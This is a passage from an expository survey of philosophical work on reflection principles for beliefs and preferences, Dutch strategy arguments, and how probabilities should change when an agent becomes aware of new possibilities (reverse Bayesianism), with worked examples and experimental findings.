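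By Wednesday, Ines has only her new preference for the ballet. It is as coherent as the old one, and no trader can use it to money-pump her if her tastes don't change again. Going back to her old preference for opera wouldn't recover the euro.

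## Reflection principles for beliefs and for preferences

On Monday, Ines expects that by Wednesday she will prefer the ballet. The money-pump argument doesn't favour either her current preference or her later one. She might choose between them by deferring to her later self, as people defer to someone who knows more than they do. Philosophers first developed this idea for beliefs.

### Van Fraassen's principle

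In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed that people should treat their later selves as experts. Let $P_0$ be a person's probabilities now and $P_1$ her probabilities at some later time. The reflection principle requires, for any proposition $A$ and any number $r$ that she thinks $P_1(A)$ might equal,

$$P_0(A \mid P_1(A) = r) = r$$

An agent should now think $A$ 70% likely, on the supposition that she will come to think it 70% likely. If she is sure that she will have some definite probability for $A$, her present probability must equal the average of the probabilities she might have, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Suppose Ines thinks Friday's forecast is equally likely to raise her probability of rain on Saturday to 0.7 or lower it to 0.1. Her probability today should then be 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.4.

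Many opinions are too vague to average, so van Fraassen (1995), in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, gives a more general version of the reflection principle: a person's present opinion must lie within the range of opinions she thinks she might hold later. He imagines a weather forecaster who announces a 50% chance of rain at six in the evening. Any data that could come in overnight will, according to the forecaster's own manual, bring the figure below 20% by eight the next morning. The evening figure is outside the range of possible morning figures, and it's hard to see what use it could be to anyone.

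People who are sure they will update by conditionalisation satisfy both versions. Each of their possible later probabilities is their present probability given some evidence they might receive, and by the laws of probability, their present probability is an average of these conditional probabilities.

### The Dutch strategy argument for conditioning

David Lewis devised the best-known argument for conditioning, and Paul Teller published it in 1973. It uses a Dutch strategy, which is a series of bets spread over time. The agent finds each bet acceptable when it is offered, but together the bets lose in every case.

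Take a cinema-goer with the same probabilities as in the earlier film example: 0.2 each for a French thriller and a French comedy, and the rest for German films. Given that the film is French, he thinks a thriller 50% likely. But suppose that on hearing that it is French, he would lower this figure to 25%. A bookmaker who knows this can offer him three bets, each of which he will consider fair at the time:

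- Bet 1, before he hears the language: he pays €50 for a ticket worth €100 if the film is a thriller, and gets his money back if the film is German.
- Bet 2, also before he hears the language: he pays €10 for a ticket worth €25 if the film is French.
- Bet 3, only if he hears that the film is French: for €25, he sells a ticket worth €100 if it is a thriller.

| Net gain in euros | French thriller | French comedy | German film |
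|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | +50 | −50 | 0 |
| Bet 2 | +15 | +15 | −10 |
| Bet 3 | −75 | +25 | no bet |
| Total | −10 | −10 | −10 |

His loss is the €100 stake times his probability that the film is French (0.4) times the gap between 50% and 25%. If he would instead move up to 75%, the bookmaker could swap sides on Bet 1, sell him a ticket for €75 at the third step, and make the same profit.

Isaac Levi and Patrick Maher objected that an agent who sees such bets coming will refuse the first ones, as Ines does with the swap pump. Even so, the bets reveal a conflict in the cinema-goer's attitudes. He values a ticket on a thriller at €50 if the film is French, yet he would sell one for €25 in that situation.

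The bookmaker has to choose his side of Bet 1 and the size of Bet 2 before anyone hears the language, so he needs to know how the cinema-goer would respond. The argument therefore counts against a plan or disposition that the cinema-goer already has. If the cinema-goer has neither, and just finds himself at 25% after hearing the news, the bookmaker could not have prepared the bets. Pettigrew (2019), in *What is conditionalization, and why should we do it?*, shows that extending the argument to a person's actual change of belief requires further premises. One set is that people know the range of evidence they might receive, that they must plan how to respond to each possibility, and that they must then carry out the plan. Philosophers have disputed all three.

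Pettigrew finds that even the argument about plans depends on the assumption that a plan allows only one response to each piece of evidence. In his example, a meteorologist wants to know where a hurricane has come ashore. She gives probabilities of 60% to Panama City and 20% to Pensacola, both in Florida, and 15% to Mobile and 5% to Biloxi, which are outside it. If she learns that the hurricane hit Florida, conditioning would give her 75% for Panama City and 25% for Pensacola. Suppose her plan instead lets her adopt either 70% and 30% or 80% and 20%, and gives her the same choice for Mobile and Biloxi if the hurricane hit elsewhere. No Dutch strategy works against her, because her present probabilities are a weighted average of all the results her plan permits. If such plans are allowed, the argument shows only that she must become certain of what she has learned.

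### Drugs, sirens and self-doubt

Van Fraassen originally defended reflection with the same kind of bets, replacing a proposition like "the film is French" with "my later probability for $A$ will be $r$". But people sometimes have good reason to distrust their later opinions. David Christensen imagined a drug, LSQ, that makes people 99% sure they can fly by flapping their arms. Suppose a woman thinks there is an even chance that she will take LSQ tonight. The reflection principle requires her probability that she can fly, given that she will be 99% sure of it tomorrow, to be 99%, but she sensibly keeps it at 1%.

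A bookmaker can exploit her for this. Tonight he pays her €1 for a ticket that pays €100 if she can fly, but the sale counts only if she takes the drug. She also bets him €49 at even odds that she will take it. If she does, she will happily pay him €99 tomorrow for a ticket with the same payoff. If she doesn't take the drug, she loses €49. If she does, she gains €1 and €49 but pays €99, so she again loses €49.

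Ordinary forgetting is also a problem for reflection about beliefs. William Talbott described someone who is eating spaghetti and knows that she will later forget this meal and remember only that she has spaghetti for dinner one night in ten. She will then be 10% confident that she had spaghetti tonight, but she shouldn't be only 10% confident of it now.

By 1995 van Fraassen no longer relied on Dutch books to defend the principle. His new defence centres on Ulysses, who thinks that steering towards the rocks would be disastrous but expects to think, once he hears the Sirens, that it would bring peace and happiness. Van Fraassen argues that if Ulysses will still be able to manage his own opinions, integrity requires him to commit now to changing his mind only for good reasons, and he shouldn't predict that a song will win him over. If he won't be able to, what he shouts from the mast won't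 really be his opinion, and the principle doesn't apply to it.

This defence depends on a prior judgement about which later states count as a person's own opinions. That judgement is easy for someone talking in their sleep, but harder for a dinner guest who has drunk a lot of wine and insists that he is fit to drive. Maher used a similar case against the principle, and van Fraassen concedes that there is a slippery slope. The guest seems to believe what he is saying, and the obvious reason to set his belief aside is that it came from the wine rather than from evidence about his driving.

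Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, builds that reason into the principle. A person must obey reflection if she is certain that she will condition on true evidence. Given some idealising assumptions, this qualified principle follows from the laws of probability. If she expects to depart from conditioning, she should correct for the error:

$$P_0(A \mid P_1(A) = r) = r - D_r$$

Here $D_r$ is the amount by which she expects $r$ to exceed the probability that her evidence will support. Suppose you are 90% sure that a magician friend knows how a fair coin landed, and you know he is so persuasive that you will become certain of whatever he reports. If he says heads, there is a 90% chance that he knows, a 5% chance that he guessed right and a 5% chance that he guessed wrong. Your probability for heads, given that you will become certain of it, should therefore be 0.95, so $D_1$ is 0.05. For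 the woman who may take LSQ, the correction cancels the drug's whole effect.

Briggs also explains why the bets against this agent don't show that she is irrational. Briggs's test is to take the bets that a person's actual attitudes support and work out how they would turn out in every possible world, including worlds where she has other attitudes. If the bets lose in every world, her attitudes are incoherent. If they lose only in worlds where she has the attitudes that support them, they exploit self-doubt, the suspicion that one's own attitudes are or will be incoherent.

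The cinema-goer's bets lose €10 whatever film is showing, so he is incoherent. If the woman doesn't take the drug, she makes only the first two bets and loses €49. If she took it, those two bets would win her €50, and she would lose the money only by making the €99 bet, which her actual beliefs don't support. She is right to doubt herself, and the bookmaker profits from that doubt. If she does take the drug and comes to believe that she can fly, she does violate conditioning.

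The test gives different results for these two people only if it treats the cinema-goer's plan as an attitude he actually has. When the film is German, he never makes Bet 3 either, and Bets 1 and 2 alone would have won him €65 if the film had been a French thriller. To find him incoherent, one has to hold fixed his readiness to sell at €25, but not the woman's readiness to pay €99 if she takes the drug. The best justification for this is that he endorses his plan, whereas she only predicts what the drug will do to her. On Monday, Ines also predicts her future love of ballet but doesn't endorse it, so the euro she pays the trader looks more like a cost of self-doubt than a sign of incoherence.

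In *Reflection and conditionalization*, van Fraassen (2023) continues the debate over how these principles relate. He replies to Michael Rescorla, who studies the connection using a weaker notion of sure loss and agents that know less about their own beliefs.

### Two versions of preference reflection

Van Fraassen's 1995 paper also applies reflection to values. To a boy called Pierino, one block is now worth three marbles, but he knows that in a year one marble will be worth three blocks to him. He sells three marbles for one block now, buys them back in a year for nine blocks, and ends up eight blocks poorer. To avoid such trades, Pierino's present exchange rate must lie within the range of rates he thinks he might have later. The bets against the woman who doubts herself rely on the same kind of double trade.

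Preference reflection can take a simpler, ordinal form: if you are certain that you will prefer A to B, prefer A to B now. Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, gives a version that uses averages. Write $D_0(X)$ for how desirable $X$ is to you now and $D_1(X)$ for how desirable it will be later. His principle, Desire Reflection, is

$$D_0(X) = E_0[D_1(X)]$$

where $E_0$ is the average according to your present probabilities. The principle allows tastes to change. You can prefer the taste of bananas today and know that you will prefer oranges tomorrow. But it rules out wanting a banana for tomorrow's lunch while knowing that tomorrow morning you will want an orange for that same lunch. Ines violates it on Monday, since both of her tickets are for Saturday.

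Averaging runs into a problem when Ines isn't sure what she will want. Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that she will still love opera on Wednesday and an even chance that she will have come to love ballet. The table shows three ways to write the same two possible sets of preferences.

| Scale for the ballet lover | Show | Utility if she loves opera | Utility if she loves ballet | Average |
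|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Opera | 10 | 5 | 7.5 |
| | Ballet | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| Doubled | Opera | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| | Ballet | 5 | 20 | 12.5 |
| Divided by five | Opera | 10 | 1 | 5.5 |
| | Ballet | 5 | 2 | 3.5 |

On the original scale she should be indifferent, on the doubled scale she should prefer the ballet, and on the reduced scale she should prefer the opera. A utility function's unit is arbitrary, so nothing in her preferences makes one of these scales correct. (Changing the origin does no harm here, because it adds the same amount to both averages.)

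Exchange rates describe preferences at a single time, but averaging the possible future rates fails too. Suppose Pierino is equally likely to end up valuing a block at three marbles or at a third of a marble. The average is 1⅔ marbles per block. But a marble will then be worth either a third of a block or three blocks, which averages 1⅔ blocks per marble. Averaging therefore implies both that a block is worth more than a marble and that a marble is worth more than a block, which is a contradiction.

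Arntzenius recognises the problem and requires only that some permissible choice of scales make the equation true. If Ines may rescale each possible later utility function separately, this requirement is very weak. Her Monday preference for the opera satisfies it even if she is 99% sure that she will come to love ballet, because scaling down the ballet-loving utility function far enough offsets its high probability. The requirement constrains her only when all her possible later preferences agree, and then the ordinal version gives the same answer without averaging.

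He also mentions fixing the scale by holding the desirability of every complete possible world constant over time. That would make the averages meaningful, but it would also rule out fundamental preference change, which is the case in which Ines needs advice. Another option is to set the best outcome at 1 and the worst at 0 in each function. The averages would then depend on which outcomes are on the list, and thinking of one extremely good new outcome could reverse the verdict on opera and ballet.

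### When more information isn't enough

Arntzenius's own argument relies only on the weaker principle that conditioning on evidence should never by itself lead to violations of Desire Reflection. He defends this principle by imagining a friend who starts with your beliefs and utilities, then learns more, and may advise you but not tell you what she has learned. He argues that you should take her advice, and that you should likewise trust a later self who differs from you only in being better informed.

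*Desire Reflection*, a blog post from 2008, gives a counterexample. Mary can pay $1 for a lottery ticket that gives her a 50% chance of winning $1,000. Because of an administrative error, she has a 0.01% chance of winning even if she doesn't buy one. She sensibly decides to buy. Later she learns whether she has won, but she has forgotten by then whether she bought a ticket. If she has won, she will hope she didn't buy one, since $1,000 is better than $999. If she hasn't, she will hope the same, since losing nothing is better than losing $1. So she is right to buy the ticket, even though she can be certain in advance that she will prefer not to have bought it.

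The case shows that even the ordinal version needs a restriction. Mary's choice affects what she will learn, and once she knows that she has won, she values "I didn't buy a ticket" as news, even though she would almost certainly have won nothing without one. Arntzenius's defence of his weaker principle covers information that a person could get before acting, and Mary can't get hers until afterwards. The blog post accepts a conditional version: given that you will value something at a certain level, you should value it at that level now. If we suppose that Mary will value not buying at $1,000, then not buying means winning without a ticket, which she already values at $1,000.

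In Arntzenius's argument, the friend who advises you has the same utilities as you, so the argument can't support deferring to a later self whose utilities differ. If the friend loved ballet and you loved opera, you wouldn't have to adopt her ranking just because she knew more about Saturday's programme. To defend the full principle, Arntzenius offers an analogy with intransitive preferences and a version of the swap pump in which a merchant sells coffee and orange juice. He grants that foresight would stop you from paying, and says only that there is "something deeply worrying" about foreseeable reversals.

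### Being glad afterwards

People often use the ordinal version without naming it. Someone choosing between working on a paper and going to the cinema may decide to work because she realises she will be glad tomorrow that she did. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, looks for a principle that could justify this. On her candidate principle, a person should prefer something now if she reasonably believes that she will later have a reasonable preference for it and won't then be in a worse position to judge facts or values. These conditions exclude cases involving mind-altering drugs or misleading evidence, but Harman argues that the principle is still false.

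One of Harman's counterexamples is a fourteen-year-old who has decided to conceive a child. The girl can predict that she will love the child and reasonably be glad that she went ahead, but she should still prefer to wait until she is older. In another, parents have decided against a cochlear implant for their deaf baby. They will love the adult their child becomes, and will reasonably be glad that this person exists as they are. Harman thinks the parents should still prefer the implant now. That depends on her controversial view that being deaf is worse than being able to hear, but the counterexample requires only the weaker claim that the parents don't have to prefer their own choice.

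A defender of the principle could reply that love has distorted the young mother's judgement, so she is in a worse position to judge than before. Harman answers that the mother may know that things would have gone better if she had waited. Her preference rests on her love for a particular child, and she makes no mistake about how the alternatives compare. She couldn't have had that love before the child existed, so the same preference would have been unreasonable then.

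The girl would also be glad if she waited, since she would love the child she had later and wouldn't wish that she had conceived at fourteen. Harman points out that this doesn't fully explain the mistake in her reasoning, because she could still conclude that both options are reasonable, and conceiving at fourteen isn't. Such reasoning works only when the later gladness indicates that the choice was good. Being glad to have finished the paper usually indicates this, but a mother can love her child even if she chose badly.

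### What would make a later preference an authority

Harman explains the difference by saying that beliefs always aim at the truth, which stays the same over time, while reasonable preferences can change with the person. How much of the case for reflection still holds if he is right depends on why Ines, on Thursday, should trust the opinion she will have on Friday about Saturday's weather.

The present and future opinions must be about the same thing. Reflection for beliefs fails without this condition, as a reader of the blog post pointed out. Suppose a hurdler races over high hurdles today and low ones tomorrow. Tomorrow she will rightly believe that the hurdles on the track are easy to clear, but she shouldn't believe it today. Preferences can meet the condition if their objects have dates, as Saturday's opera and ballet do.

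The weather is also an independent standard for both opinions, and on Friday Ines will have all of Thursday's evidence and more. That is why it makes sense to ask by how much a later probability will be too high, which Briggs's $D_r$ measures. For a taste in ballet, it isn't clear what standard would make the later preference too strong or too weak.

According to subjectivists, a person's reasons ultimately come from her desires. Shemmer's *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring* discusses Derek Parfit's objection that subjectivism can't explain why future reasons have authority in the present, and accepts that future reasons sometimes have this authority. Some subjectivists hold that only current desires are fundamental sources of reasons. On that view, Ines should take Wednesday's taste into account on Monday only if she already cares about satisfying it. If she does,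 perhaps because she wants to see whichever show she will enjoy more, her present preference for the ballet follows from a desire she has now, and she needs no principle of deference. If she doesn't, her wanting something different later gives her no reason to want it now.

A subjectivist could instead count future desires as sources of reasons in their own right. Ines would then have some reason on Monday to choose the ballet, but she would still have her present reason to choose the opera. It's unclear why the later desire should replace the earlier one rather than be weighed against it. Weighing them would require comparing their strengths, which brings back the problem of scale.

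Realists about value hold that some things are better than others whatever anyone wants, so they can model a reflection principle for preferences more closely on the one for beliefs. According to the Desire-as-Belief thesis, a rational person desires something exactly as much as she expects it to be good. Suppose Ines accepts this and is sure that the opera has a value of 10. She thinks the ballet has an even chance of being worth 20 or 4, and she will find out on Wednesday by watching a recording. The ballet's expected value is 12, so on Monday she should prefer the ballet, although there is an even chance that on Wednesday she will prefer the opera. Averaging makes sense here because both possible later preferences are estimates on the same scale of goodness.

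Many philosophers think David Lewis proved that this thesis is inconsistent with Bayesian decision theory. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) replies that his argument relies on a condition that is inconsistent with the version of the theory he was using. Even if the thesis is coherent, it implies that Ines's change of preference is a change in her beliefs about value. A realist who thinks that people can also come to love ballet without learning anything about its value has no more reason to defer to that love than to the effects of LSQ. If Harman is right, a perfectly reasonable preference may favour the worse of two outcomes, so even a realist can't conclude that a later preference is a guide to what is better just because it is reasonable.

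Briggs discusses a change of standards that falls between these cases. An agnostic is considering a doctorate at the fictional William James University, where all the professors think it legitimate to choose what to believe. He is 90% sure that studying there would make him believe in God. If he thinks the course would distort his judgement, he needn't defer to his later belief. If he thinks it would make him sensitive to a kind of evidence he now misses, he should defer to it. He can ask which description is right because there is a fact about whether God exists. Ines could ask the same about a course in ballet appreciation if she thought ballet had a value she was missing, but a pure subjectivist could answer only by consulting her own desires.

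In any case, preference reflection would require present preferences to defer to expected future ones. *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle* (Spohn 2023) describes van Fraassen's original principle as forward-looking and concerned with learning or favourable changes in general. If Ines had to obey preference reflection, her mistake would be preferring the opera on Monday, and she could correct it by starting to prefer the ballet two days early. On Wednesday, whether she obeyed the principle would depend on how her new preference compared with those she expected to have on Thursday or Friday, and her Monday preference would no longer matter. If she had given the change zero probability on Monday, she wouldn't have violated the principle on either day.

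## How old preferences and probabilities carry over when new possibilities appear

Reflection principles and money pumps concern changes that an agent expects. An agent can't plan for a possibility they have never thought of, so theories of awareness growth address what should happen to the agent's existing attitudes when new possibilities appear. Most of this literature argues for or against the rule that Karni and Vierø (2010) proposed in *Reverse Bayesianism*.

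### States built from acts and consequences

Savage took the list of states as given. Karni and Vierø build it from two shorter lists, the acts an agent could perform and the consequences it knows about. Each state specifies which consequence each act would have. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, give the example of an injured athlete who can take a painkiller or go without. As far as he knows, he will be ready to compete either next month or not until next year. Either act could lead to either consequence, so there are four states.

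| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the drug | Next month | Next month | Next year | Next year |
| Go without | Next month | Next year | Next month | Next year |

With $m$ acts and $n$ consequences there are $n^m$ states. A third consequence, such as never competing again, raises the number to $3^2 = 9$. The four old states remain and five new ones are added, which is called expansion. A third act, such as surgery, would raise the number to $2^3 = 8$. Each old state would split in two, one for each consequence surgery could have, which is called refinement. The agent can also regard some states as impossible. The athlete is sure he won't be ready next month without the drug, so he rules out states 1 and 3. He gives states 2 and 4 a probability of 0.5 each.

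At every level of awareness, the agent maximises expected utility over acts that assign a lottery to each state, with known consequences as the prizes. Two axioms connect its preferences before and after the discovery of a new consequence:

- Invariant risk preferences: the agent ranks lotteries over the old consequences just as it did before.
- Awareness consistency: if two acts differ only in the old states, the agent ranks them just as it did before it knew about the new states.

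Together with the axioms of expected utility, these imply that the old states keep their relative probabilities. If $P$ is the old probability function and $P^+$ the new one, then for any two old states $s$ and $s'$ that the agent thought possible,

$$\frac{P^+(s)}{P^+(s')} = \frac{P(s)}{P(s')}$$

Reverse Bayesianism adds new possibilities and scales down the probabilities of the old ones in the same proportion, the reverse of conditioning, which deletes possibilities and scales up the rest. Suppose you give cold rain tomorrow a probability of 0.4 and cold snow 0.1, with other kinds of weather making up the rest. Then you realise that it could be misty, and you give mist a probability of 0.2. That leaves 0.8 for everything you had considered before. Cold rain falls to 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 and cold snow to 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, so cold rain is still four times as likely as cold snow. If you then learned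 that there would be no mist, conditioning would take you back to 0.4 and 0.1.

The rule doesn't determine how much probability mist should get. If you had given it 0.5, the new figures would have been 0.2 and 0.05, which have the same ratio. Karni and Vierø reply that standard Bayesian theory doesn't determine an agent's priors either. In *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021) add an assumption that narrows the choice.

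### Where stable utility enters

Karni and Vierø's axiom of invariant risk preferences requires the agent to rank lotteries over the old consequences in the same order before and after a discovery. The agent's old and new utility functions can therefore differ on those consequences only in origin and unit, so they can be scaled to agree on all of them. The axiom doesn't restrict the utility of the new consequence. One of Karni and Vierø's examples is the arrival of syphilis in Europe, which added a consequence that Europeans had never connected with sex. In this model, Europeans could change their behaviour in response, but the news couldn't change how they ranked two consequences they already knew about, such as having a small family and having a large one.

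The stability of utility is therefore an assumption of the theory. Dominiak and Tserenjigmid (2018), in *Belief consistency and invariant risk preferences*, proved that it doesn't need a separate axiom, because awareness consistency and the expected-utility axioms already imply it. The derivation is the same as the earlier one from dynamic consistency, with the old states in place of the event that the agent learns. The same objection applies, because for acts that yield one lottery throughout the old states, awareness consistency is just the claim that tastes for old consequences don't change. Someone could reject the axiom for these acts and still accept it for acts that bear on probabilities.

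### When a discovery rules out old states

The athlete then discovers that the painkiller is highly addictive. If he takes it, he will need rehabilitation, so he won't be able to compete next month and might never compete again. Only two states are now possible. In both, he will be ready next year if he doesn't take the drug. If he does, he will be ready next year in one state and never in the other.

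State 2, in which the drug gets the athlete ready for next month, used to have a probability of 0.5 and now has a probability of zero. Karni and Vierø's original model excluded such cases by assuming that possible states remain possible. Karni and colleagues relax this assumption by restricting awareness consistency to states that are possible both before and after the discovery. For the athlete, only state 4 meets this condition, so there is no ratio of probabilities to preserve. The drug used to offer him an even chance of an early return, which gave him a reason to take it, but now going without it is at least as good in every possible state. He still prefers an early return to a late one, so this is a derived preference change.

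If a discovery ruled out every old state, the restricted axiom would apply only to pairs of acts with the same results in every possible state, so it would not constrain probabilities or utilities. The person who stops believing in toxins is in roughly this position, unless they can find states that belong to both of their world-models.

Other extensions relax the assumptions about the agent. *Probabilistic Sophistication and Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2013) shows that the rule doesn't depend on expected utility, as long as the agent's choices reflect a single probability function. Schipper (2025) considers an agent that has several candidate probability functions and acts on the one it trusts most. Each candidate follows reverse Bayesianism, but becoming aware of a new event can change which one the agent trusts most, so the agent may abandon its old ratios. Schipper suggests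 that this model may suit transformative experiences and ideas better than the original rule.

### Keeping old attitudes as conditional ones

Bradley reached a similar rule from the idea of conservative change, in his 2017 book *Decision Theory with a Human Face*. Let $T$ be the proposition that one of the old possibilities is true. For any old proposition $A$, the rule is

$$P^+(A \mid T) = P(A)$$

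In the weather example, $T$ is the proposition that there won't be any mist, and 0.32/0.8 gives the old probability of 0.4. In a pure refinement, the old possibilities still cover everything, so $T$ is certain and old probabilities shouldn't change. If you thought there was a 0.2 probability of cold, cloudy weather and then wondered whether it would be humid, the probabilities of the humid and dry versions should add up to 0.2.

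Bradley intends the rule to preserve preferences as well as beliefs. If you preferred a walk to a swim before you thought of mist, you should still prefer the walk conditional on there being no mist. Your overall preference may change, because mist might spoil the walk but not the swim.

Steele and Stefánsson argue that growing awareness can give people good reasons to change the ratios. In one of their examples, your partner tells you she has to work late, but you then see her entering your best friend's house. You conclude that they are having an affair and aren't just good friends. Then someone suggests they might be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which hadn't occurred to you. You now rightly consider an affair less likely relative to a warm friendship.

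They also cite the special theory of relativity. Once physicists became aware of it and accepted it, they changed their relative confidence in hypotheses they had already considered, such as whether the measured speed of light depends on the observer's speed. This case is less clear than the affair, since accepting a theory involves more than becoming aware of it.

Bradley's conditional rule can handle the case of the suspected affair, because you can be just as suspicious as before on the supposition that nobody is planning a party. The rule has more trouble with refinement. Steele and Stefánsson return to the cinema-goer who realises that the film's dialogue might be easy or hard to follow. He expects easy dialogue because he thinks the cinema's owner is simple-minded. He also associates easy dialogue with thrillers, so he becomes more confident that tonight's film is a thriller. No old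 possibility has disappeared and no new genre has been added, so by Bradley's rule the probability of a thriller should have stayed the same.

A defender could say that the cinema-goer should have drawn this conclusion earlier, since he already knew what the owner was like. Steele and Stefánsson answer that he couldn't connect the owner's character with the genre until he thought about the difficulty of the language. Another defence divides the change into two steps, so that the ratios stay fixed when he becomes aware of the distinction and change when he then learns something. But he doesn't seem to learn anything in the second step. Steele and Stefánsson also reject the idea that "thriller" expresses a different proposition once he has drawn the distinction. If every growth in awareness replaced all the old propositions, there would be none left for the rule to apply to.

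They leave open whether the conditional rule holds for pure expansion. It seems too strict, at least in the cinema case. The cinema-goer has a sensible reason for his new opinion, but the rule forbids him to act on that reason because of when he noticed it.

### The singer and the coin

In an earlier version of their paper, Steele and Stefánsson suggested restricting reverse Bayesianism to pairs of propositions for which the growth in awareness is evidentially irrelevant. It is irrelevant if both propositions are incompatible with the new possibilities, or if supposing that one of the new possibilities is true would leave the ratio of their probabilities unchanged. In *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes*, Mahtani (2021) uses two cases to argue that no restriction of this kind will work.

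In the first, you are staying in a flat that your friend Bob rents from a landlord who also lives there. You hear someone singing in the shower and give the landlord and Bob a probability of 0.5 each. Since Bob is the only tenant you have thought of, you also give 0.5 to the proposition that the singer is a tenant. Then you realize there might be another tenant. If all the old ratios stayed the same, "Bob" and "a tenant" would have to remain equally likely, and the other tenant would get a probability of zero. It seems more reasonable to lower the probabilities of the landlord and Bob equally.

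In the second case, someone is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin. You think the tails side always shows a lion, so you give heads and the lion a probability of 0.5 each. Then you realise that some of these coins have Stonehenge on the tails side. The probability of Stonehenge should come entirely from the lion, because a new design doesn't make a fair coin more likely to land tails. The table shows reasonable new probabilities if the new possibility gets 0.1 in each case.

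| Case | Possibility | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singer | Landlord | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| | Bob | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| | Another tenant | not considered | 0.1 |
| Coin | Heads | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| | Lion | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| | Stonehenge | not considered | 0.1 |

The restricted rule gives the right answer for the singer. The landlord and Bob are both incompatible with another tenant, so their ratio stays the same, while the ratio of "landlord" to "a tenant" can change. But heads and the lion are both incompatible with Stonehenge too, so the rule also lowers heads to 0.45. The old probabilities and the logical relations between the propositions are the same in both cases, so a rule that uses only these can't give both 0.45 for the landlord and 0.5 for heads.

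Mahtani argues that people have attitudes to possibilities they have never consciously considered. Suppose you turn on the kitchen tap, and the singer shouts at the landlord to fix the water, adding that he and Bob are both tenants. You will be mildly surprised if this is your first visit to what looks like shared housing, but astonished if you have often stayed in the flat and thought you knew everyone who lived there. You hadn't thought of another tenant in either case, so the difference must come from something else in your state of mind. If these background attitudes are probabilities, conditioning on whatever prompted the new thought can explain the change of mind. Mahtani admits that unprompted changes of mind are harder to explain, and doesn't try to cover radically new concepts or transformative experiences.

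### Two defences of the Bayesian approach

Roussos argues that the difficulty arises in awareness revision, the stage before belief extension, when the agent has to decide which propositions in its new world-model correspond to those in the old one. He reformulates reverse Bayesianism to take that matching as an input, and proposes that agents match propositions conservatively, preserving any earlier reasoning that the discovery doesn't affect. In the coin example, you reasoned that the coin was fair and had two sides. Learning about Stonehenge doesn't affect that reasoning, so heads and tails carry over, and tails divides into two possibilities. In the singer example, the discovery does affect your reasoning, because you relied on a list of the people in the flat and have now found that it may be incomplete.

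This deals with both cases, but the way propositions are matched now determines much of what the ratios were supposed to determine. Roussos's model lets the agent choose how to match propositions, so two people with the same old probabilities could obey the reformulated rule and reach different new probabilities.

de Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues that all awareness growth is refinement and that orthodox Bayesian theory can represent it without any changes. Someone receives a wrapped book and wonders whether it is a novel or a collection of poems. They have never heard of short stories. The usual description is that short stories expand their list of possibilities. According to de Canson, the list already had a third entry, "something else", and the discovery splits it into "short stories" and "something else still". Such an entry is a catch-all proposition.

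Many philosophers reject catch-alls because they don't see how anyone could sensibly assign a probability to something they can't describe. De Canson replies that people often know a good deal about a catch-all without knowing what is in it. A recipient who knows that the giver loves experimental literature can infer that the book may well be something other than a novel or poems. A physicist who knows how many past theories have failed has good reason to think the true theory is one nobody has thought of. Some clear possibilities are also hard to assess. The recipient may know exactly what a novel is and still have no idea whether this friend would choose one.

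Catch-alls also help connect the two approaches. Suppose that before you thought of mist, your probabilities were 0.32 for cold rain, 0.08 for cold snow and 0.2 for some kind of weather you hadn't thought of. Given the weather you had thought of, your probabilities for cold rain and cold snow were then 0.4 and 0.1. When mist occurs to you and takes over the whole catch-all, none of your unconditional probabilities has to change. The same revision looks like scaling 0.4 and 0.1 down to 0.32 and 0.08 on Karni and Vierø's account, and like dividing up the catch-all on de Canson's.

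The singer and the coin would also start out with different probabilities. You would have kept 0.1 for some other singer and a separate 0.1 for some other design on the tails side. But this changes Mahtani's example, in which you were sure that the tails side always showed a lion. If you gave other designs no probability, conditioning could never give them any. De Canson's account therefore requires that people who seem certain their list of possibilities is complete usually aren't. It also leaves open whether the cinema-goer should think a thriller more likely, since dividing "thriller" into versions with easy and hard dialogue doesn't settle this by itself. De Canson treats how to represent awareness growth as a separate problem from what norms govern it.

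### Whether people follow the rule

*Reverse Bayesianism* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments that tested the rule. In the first, 344 students in Germany watched 20 draws from an urn containing 24 balls worth 80 each and 36 worth 190 each, and had to estimate the proportions. The experimenters then revealed a second urn and emptied its 15 balls, all of the same new value, into the first. The true shares of the old balls fell from 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.32 and 0.48, and the new balls made up the remaining 0.2.

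The experiment had four versions, which differed in the value of the new balls and in what participants knew beforehand. Average estimates of each old share fell by 7 to 14 percentage points, but the average ratio between the old shares changed by less than 0.04. In three versions, Becker and colleagues found no systematic change in the ratio. In the fourth, the ratio moved in one direction for 61 participants, moved in the other for 29, and stayed constant for 10. Only about a fifth of participants across all four versions kept exactly the same ratio, so the rule describes the group much better than it describes individuals.

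It is also easy to see why the rule should hold for the urn, since adding new balls can't change how many old ones there are of each kind. Anyone who wants accurate estimates should therefore keep the ratio. A case more like the affair or the coin would be a harder test of the rule.

Before the second urn appeared, 327 of the 344 participants gave estimates that added up to exactly 1, leaving nothing for other kinds of ball. Becker and colleagues had told 193 of them that new balls might be added, and 182 of these still left nothing over. This is awkward for the view that people have a catch-all in mind all along, though participants may simply have assumed that their answers should add up to 1. The same warning did affect how much they valued the urn. Those who received it wanted about 137 on average to give up a draw, compared with about 110 for participants who had heard that the urn contained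 only two kinds of prize. The draw would take place after the new balls had gone in, so they may have been hoping for something better. (Becker and colleagues caution that this method tends to produce higher valuations for more uncertain prospects.)

In the second experiment, 174 business students at Warwick drew marbles from virtual urns and, after each draw, estimated the share of each colour they had seen and of any they hadn't. When a new colour appeared, the ratios between known colours again did not change significantly, after correction for multiple tests. But participants gave the new colour and the colours still unseen more probability in total than they had reserved for unseen colours before the draw. If they had only divided up this catch-all probability, the total would have stayed the same. However, drawing a marble of a new colour is also evidence about how common that colour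 is.

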